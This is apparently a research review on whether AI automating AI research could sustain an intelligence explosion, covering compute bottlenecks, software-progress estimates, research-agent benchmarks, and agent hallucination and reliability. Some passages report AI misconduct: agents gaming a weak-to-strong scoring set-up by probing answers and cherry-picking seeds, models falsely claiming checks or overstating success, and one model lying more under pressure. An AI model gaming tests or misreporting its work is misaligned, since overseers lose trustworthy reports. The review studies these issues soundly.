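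Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

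Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other. But this estimate assumes that a unit of compute was as useful to a researcher in 2014 as in 2024. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to find out what works on them. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing compute with the number of experiments that could be run near the size of the largest training runs. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

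The same data can lead to opposite conclusions because the first version uses the price of a unit of compute, while the second uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models. Suppose the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth of what it was while the largest training run becomes 1,000 times bigger. An experiment at the scale of the largest models then costs 100 times as much. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. In the first version, they are buying more of something that got cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. In the second, they are spending more on something that got more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

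Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That figure is doubtful because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The error would matter little if the ratio stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, Whitfill and Wu warn, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. The second estimate's almost perfect fit to the data is not reassuring, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

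The first estimate is fragile. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a wide margin of error. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check on the data. This slightly favours the view that compute is a bottleneck, although the checks can't correct for a bad assumption that both versions share.

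Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition on r applies. If it is below 1, the loop can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The choice between the two versions depends on how much a small experiment can reveal about a large model. Developers already use small training runs to predict the performance of much larger ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. However, the benefits of some ideas appear only at large scale.

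### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that, by this measure, training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigated which inventions were responsible.

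Researchers trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed without it. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Combined, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, well short of the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they didn't test brought the total to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

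Most of the missing factor seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at low performance and about a twenty-ninth at the higher performance they could test. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

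A second change, to the balance between model size and training data, gives a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Those gains total 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It also stops in 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. But even if the result is only roughly right, it creates a problem for estimates of r. If a company invented nothing and only trained larger Transformers every year, its algorithms would seem to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but would show no improvement when measured against a standard Transformer.

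Past estimates of r may therefore attribute to research gains that came from buying chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the estimates too high for a loop running on fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until they make full use of the available training compute, and then progress stops until the company buys more.

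Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were expanding their training runs and had little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as many academic researchers already do. There is some evidence that such algorithms exist. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year at a fixed, modest level of performance, so a lot of progress doesn't require ever larger models.

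Recent estimates of total software progress are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 4.5-month doubling time in Chan and colleagues' worked example, which amounts to a little over sixfold a year. A 2026 estimate by Anson Ho is tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so algorithms now contribute more than additional compute does on these estimates, but less on the older estimate of threefold a year.

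A higher rate of software progress raises the estimate of r, if research effort grew no faster than before. If effort triples every year, r is 1.0 when efficiency also triples, about 1.7 when it grows sixfold and 2.1 when it grows tenfold. But a higher rate does not resolve Gundlach and colleagues' objection, because it doesn't show how much of the progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

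These estimates may understate r for two further reasons. Most use the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each one, which may be falling faster. Many also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, such as giving it better tools. Chan and colleagues list both reasons but don't claim to know whether the upward or downward corrections are larger.

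### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold of 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index from two estimates. They take r to be 1, because efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. They also find that doubling the compute used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its index score, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r at 1, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort to meet the threshold, which is roughly 15% per point.

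To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable boost at the start of that period. By the end, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives their figure of 9% per point, compounded. The loop would then have a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is enough to sustain acceleration.

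Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2. He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

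His chart of the loop's strength refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, so much of the disagreement is probably about the model's inputs. The table shows how the loop's strength changes with two of them. The last three columns give the strength if AI has multiplied total research effort by 1.4, 2 or 4 over those 16 points.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | r, if research effort triples each year | Effort × 1.4 | Effort × 2 | Effort × 4 |
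|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6.3 times | 1.7 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The rates of efficiency growth in the table are all published and the gains in effort look plausible, yet the resulting loop strengths differ by a factor of 13, and one is already above the threshold. That value is probably too high, because the fastest estimates of efficiency growth are also the most recent, and research effort has lately grown faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

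The fourfold gain is almost certainly too high as well. It comes from engineers' reports about their own work, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only one part of research effort. If compute accounts for two-thirds of effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, making labour four times as productive multiplies total effort by only 1.6. With r at 1, the loop's strength is then 0.19, within Naam's range. Cunningham and colleagues mention both problems and treat 9% as generous.

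Another method, which doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity, also gives a low number. Older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more copies imply that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on how much of the work AI researchers do, which Cunningham and colleagues measure by the share of research spending that goes on running them. If that share is a tenth, one point adds only 1.5% to 3% to total effort, so the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to reach the 15% threshold. Reaching it would require companies to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI.

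If r is about 1, Naam's range therefore looks closer than 0.56 to the loop's average strength since early 2025. It's a less reliable guide to the next few years, because as companies hand more work to AI, AI's share of research spending rises and the same gain in capability adds more to total effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The loop could easily be much stronger at the end of the 16 points than the average over them.

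In a note for METR, two of the people who wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

More analysis of historical data probably won't settle much, because compute, staff and software quality all rose together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and recording how much each group improves an algorithm. This would directly test whether extra thought can replace extra experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying labour, and replacing some of the human researchers with AI agents to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the people, twice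 the compute, or both.

Another useful experiment would give similar research teams AI models that score a few index points apart. Existing studies mostly compare working with AI to working without it, but the loop depends on how much the next improvement adds. A gain of about 15% per point would put the loop close to Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, while 2% would support Naam's view.

Some of the missing numbers can be obtained without experiments. AI companies know how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, but outsiders have almost no data on how much goes to running models. If companies published the split each year, researchers could improve the estimate of r and see how fast AI's share of the work is growing.

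The hardest question to test is whether algorithms discovered on small training runs keep their advantage on large ones. Answering it convincingly requires training models at the largest scale with and without the new algorithms, and only a few companies have enough chips to do that.

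## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Controlled tests can isolate what AI contributes to research, which is hard to do with historical data. Researchers either give an AI system a defined research task and compare its result with what people achieved, or compare people doing the same kind of work with and without AI. These tests mostly provide evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. None of them follows several rounds of AI helping to build better AI, so they give little direct evidence on whether a speed-up would sustain itself.

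### Tasks with an automatic score

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, was an early test. It compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on a chip. Given two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern for agents of 2024 and 2025, which beat experts on short time budgets and lost on long ones. The scores are now out of date, but they show why a short test can overstate the ability of an agent that makes quick gains and then stalls.

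Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) turned this sort of task into a search. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the model then builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models also generate AlphaEvolve's proposals, so this was an instance of AI improving the process that produces AI. But if training efficiency triples every year, in line with the older estimates, a 1% saving is worth only about three days of ordinary progress. A company would need to make such discoveries frequently, or make a few much larger ones, to change the overall pace.

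*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a larger task, post-training. This stage turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, one benchmark on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours on a single high-end chip. It has to find or create the training data, choose a method, write the code and hand in a trained model. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

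The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained. But the untrained models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Nearly all of the agent's advantage over this prompting came from one benchmark, on calling software functions correctly, where it scored 75.9%. On the other six benchmarks, it scored at most three points higher than the prompting did, and on two of those it scored at least four points lower.

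Agents did sometimes beat the professionals. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent had some advantage because it only had to improve one score, while Google's team was building a general assistant. However, Google had some advantage in computing time, since official post-training can take thousands of hours of chip time.

Scores have risen quickly since. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* has the best agent at 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from newer agents for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

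| Benchmark | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Coding | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
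| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

On this model, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained and official versions. The best agent in the original test closed about 36%, averaged over all four models. Some of that difference could come from the choice of model, but the improvement is clear enough. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version at function calling but scored little more than a quarter as high at creative writing.

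### Agents that beat their human colleagues

The strongest result comes from a problem in AI safety. Suppose people one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. Some labels are wrong, so the strong model may learn the weak model's mistakes. The aim is to get it close to the performance it would reach with correct labels. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

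gap recovered = (score achieved − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this in April 2026. Each agent could propose ideas, train models, share findings on a forum and submit predictions for scoring. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23.

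The comparison favours the agents in two ways. If the two people worked eight-hour days, the agents put in about seven times as many hours. The agents could also submit for scoring as often as they liked, which let them use the test data as practice data. Some changed an answer and watched the score to work out which answer was correct, and others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified attempts to game the set-up.

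A fairer measure is how well the ideas worked elsewhere. When the researchers applied the best method to new tasks, it recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about double the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they implemented it poorly, because they tried only one simple way of getting judgments from the model. This result still matters most for a feedback loop, which needs discoveries that also work on large models.

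The evidence is mixed on how much guidance agents need. Wen and colleagues found that a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing made their agents worse, because it stopped them from running a small experiment before committing to a large one. Giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a lot, because agents without one soon converged on similar ideas. By contrast, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores on PostTrainBench by adding structure, including one that spelled out the steps of planning, data preparation and evaluation. The right amount of structure probably depends on the task and the model.

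A follow-up suggests that the weak-to-strong result extends to other problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents found training methods that significantly reduced these behaviours while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Anthropic cautions that nobody has tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

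### Code that passes the tests but fails review

An automatic score is useful only to the extent that it matches what people want. Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR checked this in March 2026 for SWE-bench, the benchmark of real bug reports described earlier. They asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 code changes written by AI agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers also had them review human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and adjusted for the maintainers rejecting some of those too.

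Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't properly fix the bug, while others were only badly written. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally can, so an acceptance rate of half is probably too low for agents working under supervision. Even so, an agent that scores 80% on a benchmark can take over far less than 80% of such work.

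### Whole research projects

No test suite exists for a complete research paper, so developers have sent AI-written papers to the reviewers who judge human ones. In March 2026, Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results without human help. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know which papers came from AI. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

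This was a modest milestone, because workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and the team had picked the three papers from a larger number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Since AI-written papers cost little to produce, a developer can also submit many and announce only the successes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) does include its failures. Three of its four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth was accepted at a venue that required an AI system as first author.

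Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that were finished but not yet public, and asked each paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for NeurIPS. The agent could not look up the answers, and the authors had already spent months on the questions. The first question was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting its weights. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

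The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, each with $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the results were known, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on an error they could not fix. The engineering went better than most of them had predicted, but the research did not. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

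The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. Both authors found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind requested could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

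Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that the work came from AI and may have preferred their own approach, and the researchers acknowledge that they are known sceptics of imminent recursive self-improvement. A software bug also forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five. These limitations seem unlikely to have made the difference between a score of 1 or 2 and acceptance, and the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the agent used up its budget in just over two days. It found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but again made no novel contribution.

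### Newer models on open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of models newer than those used in these runs. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted all 15 with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and most failed a check on honesty and accuracy.

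None of the papers passed, but the standard was strict. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 of them lacked some required file or record. The share of scientific and reporting conditions met is more informative. It was 60% for Opus 4.8 (the model in the shadow evaluations), 80% for Opus 5.5 and 84% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, so its lead is somewhat suspect, but the improvement between the two Claude models is harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra met at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success on four of the 15 problems.

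Most of the problems are in physics, chemistry and materials science, and only a few concern machine learning. The scientists had also chosen the direction and told the agents what would count as success, which removes part of what made the shadow evaluations hard. Nobody has measured how often human researchers would meet every condition on such a list.

### Why a quick score helps so much

Agents do far better when a program can score their work in minutes or hours, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each idea an agent tries has a 1% chance of being good. With a reliable score, an agent that tries 300 ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one good one and can identify it. Suppose instead that the only judge is another AI system, which approves every good idea and 5% of bad ones. Of the 300 ideas, it would approve about three good ones and 15 bad ones, so only one in six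 approved ideas would be good. Trying more ideas would increase the number approved but not the share that are good.

An agent can also use a score to decide when to change direction. Without one, it has to judge whether an experiment disappointed because the idea is wrong or because the experiment was too small, and the agents in the shadow evaluations judged this badly. People also find this difficult. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reviewers in one experiment rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. After experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the human projects.

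Anthropic is more optimistic. It suggests that agents might make up for weak "research taste", the intuition for which ideas will work, by running enough experiments that each need little compute. The main bottleneck would then be designing evaluations that agents can't game. This argument seems right for problems like weak-to-strong supervision, where each training run took less than two hours. It is less convincing for ideas whose value appears only in the largest models, because one trial can occupy a large part of a company's chips for weeks.

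Better AI judges could make more research scorable. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research quality could also serve as a training signal, which might bring quick progress. Their AI reviewers consistently rejected bad papers, but the test included no good papers, so the reviewers may simply have rejected everything. An easy way to check would be to give the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak human papers on unpublished questions.

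Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to speed up narrow work such as making models more efficient, but doubt that this can produce explosive progress. The growth models in earlier sections give some reason for caution about that conclusion, because software progress in those models largely means greater efficiency, which is one of the easier things to score. If small experiments predict large-scale results well enough, much of the loop could run on tasks that agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues themselves say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

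### People working with AI

An AI system can speed up research without being able to complete any of it alone. Researchers can measure this speedup directly by giving people AI for some tasks and not for others. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 real tasks in large open-source projects the developers knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

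The trial did not measure the effect of today's much stronger models, and people who know a codebase thoroughly have less to gain from help than newcomers do. But it still shows that self-reports can be unreliable, because the developers misjudged the effect of AI on their time by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic engineers who reported a fourfold gain overestimated it by the same factor, the true gain would be about 2.7. There's no particular reason to expect the same error, but the calculation gives some idea of how uncertain the reported gain is.

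METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, and the margin of error again included no change. These results suggest a speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. These were presumably the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

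Such a trial becomes harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Comparing a stronger AI model with a weaker one, as the previous section suggested, would avoid this problem, because every participant would have AI.

Even an accurate estimate of the speed-up in coding would not give the speed-up in research as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that, because of Amdahl's law, speeding up some parts of research a hundredfold might change the overall pace only a little. The effect depends on how much of the work those parts make up. If agents made half of the work 100 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, research would go about twice as fast. With 90% of the work sped up, it would go about nine times as fast.

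The shadow evaluations can't provide those shares, because the agents received a question and then worked alone. An author who checked in each morning might have stopped them from abandoning good ideas after a few hours, while still leaving them the literature search, the debugging and hundreds of experiments. A test in which some authors work with an agent and others without one would measure how much the agent helps. It would need more than two papers, and authors willing to be randomly assigned to either group for several months.

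## Hallucination and unpredictable failure in long research work

An agent that works alone for days has many chances to make mistakes, with nobody there to notice them. Some of these errors are hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, such as invented results or sources. Others are bugs, bad judgments or false reports of what the agent has done. If errors built up faster than anyone corrected them, later research would rest on false results, and the feedback loop would stall.

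### Why models hallucinate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucination is a predictable result of how developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, it can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. They prove that a model's error rate when it writes statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when it labels statements as valid or invalid, given an equal mix of both. For birthdays it has never seen, the model can label dates no better than chance, so nearly every date it writes will be wrong. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model at this stage should also get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

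Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, because a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

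*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But the proof is little help in predicting how often a model will be wrong on research questions. The paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. A model with such a signal could abstain or look up the answer, if its training rewarded that.

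### Current rates

The best models of late 2026 can recall many facts but still guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and scores models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, answering 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. On the questions it fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining a little more than half the time. Gemini 4 Argon does this only 4% of the time. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, so a low rate doesn't require broad factual recall.

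OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had got them wrong, so the results don't measure how often Astra makes errors in ordinary use. Two Stanford researchers also pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the card does not always properly explain OpenAI's tests.

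A research agent can look up facts, so false reports about its own work are probably a bigger problem than factual errors. OpenAI tested models on coding tasks that tempt them to claim actions or checks they never carried out. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra did. OpenAI also had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 real internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged about one in seven of these new turns for low-severity misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence and overclaiming success. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about one in five.

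Anthropic's models have improved too, though not on every measure. Citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the technology firm Digital Applied (2026) reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time in one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic acknowledges that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often lies when a developer instructs it to.

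### How errors build up

Suppose a project has 100 steps, each depending on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If checks catch and fix nine errors in ten, the chance that a step leaves an error behind falls to 0.1%, and the project succeeds about 90% of the time. With the same checks, a 1,000-step project would succeed about 37% of the time, so the checks let the agent take on projects ten times as long at the same success rate.

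Agents may not catch that many. OpenAI tests models on 41 bugs that came up in its own research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%). At that rate, the 100-step project would succeed about 80% of the time. The comparison is rough. An agent would probably catch a larger share of everyday errors, since these bugs were harder than most. But Astra was looking for a problem, and an agent in the middle of its own project may have no reason to suspect one.

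These calculations assume that errors are independent, with the same small risk at every step of every task. METR's time horizons test that assumption.

### Uneven failure

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates of that model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates are about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10. If an agent failed at a constant rate, the ratio would be only about 3.1 (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8).

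METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results. The table compares a constant failure rate with a logistic curve drawn through the two Opus 4.6 estimates.

| Time a human expert needs | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 93% | 80% |
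| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 30% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 20% |

Opus 4.6 fails more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply, but its success rate also falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. (The bottom two rows extrapolate beyond the tasks METR can use reliably.) The pattern probably arises because some kinds of task are hard for the agent even when they are short, while it can do others at almost any length. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Opus 4.5 passed only about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. It passed about a third of the tasks near that length on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

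This pattern limits how much an agent can gain by trying again. On METR's figures, GPT-5 would solve at most about two-thirds of two-hour tasks in five attempts, even with a perfect way of recognising successes. If each attempt were a coin toss, five attempts would solve 97% of them. But a company that learns which tasks its agents always pass can delegate those with very little checking.

Some of the gap could come from the measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that it timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Errors in those estimates would make success seem to depend less on length than it does. The results also depend on the statistical model. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. That is far too small a change to turn a ratio of 10 into 3,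 but the effect of the estimated task times is harder to judge. People may fail unevenly as well. One comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that Claude's success now falls with task length about as gradually as that of the human experts METR tested.

The newest models are too capable for this test because METR's measurements are limited to 16 hours. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. If so, a tenfold gap means a delay of 3.3 doublings, which is nearly two years at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months and less at a faster rate. On this view, uneven failure delays reliable automation of long tasks but doesn't prevent it.

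### Consistency, robustness and predictability

A research manager needs to know whether an agent would succeed again on the same task, and whether it can tell when it has failed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured both for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 customer-service tasks five times each. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

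Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general-assistant tasks. Consistency remained low. Its score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, while one it passes four times in five scores only 0.36. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a problem. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

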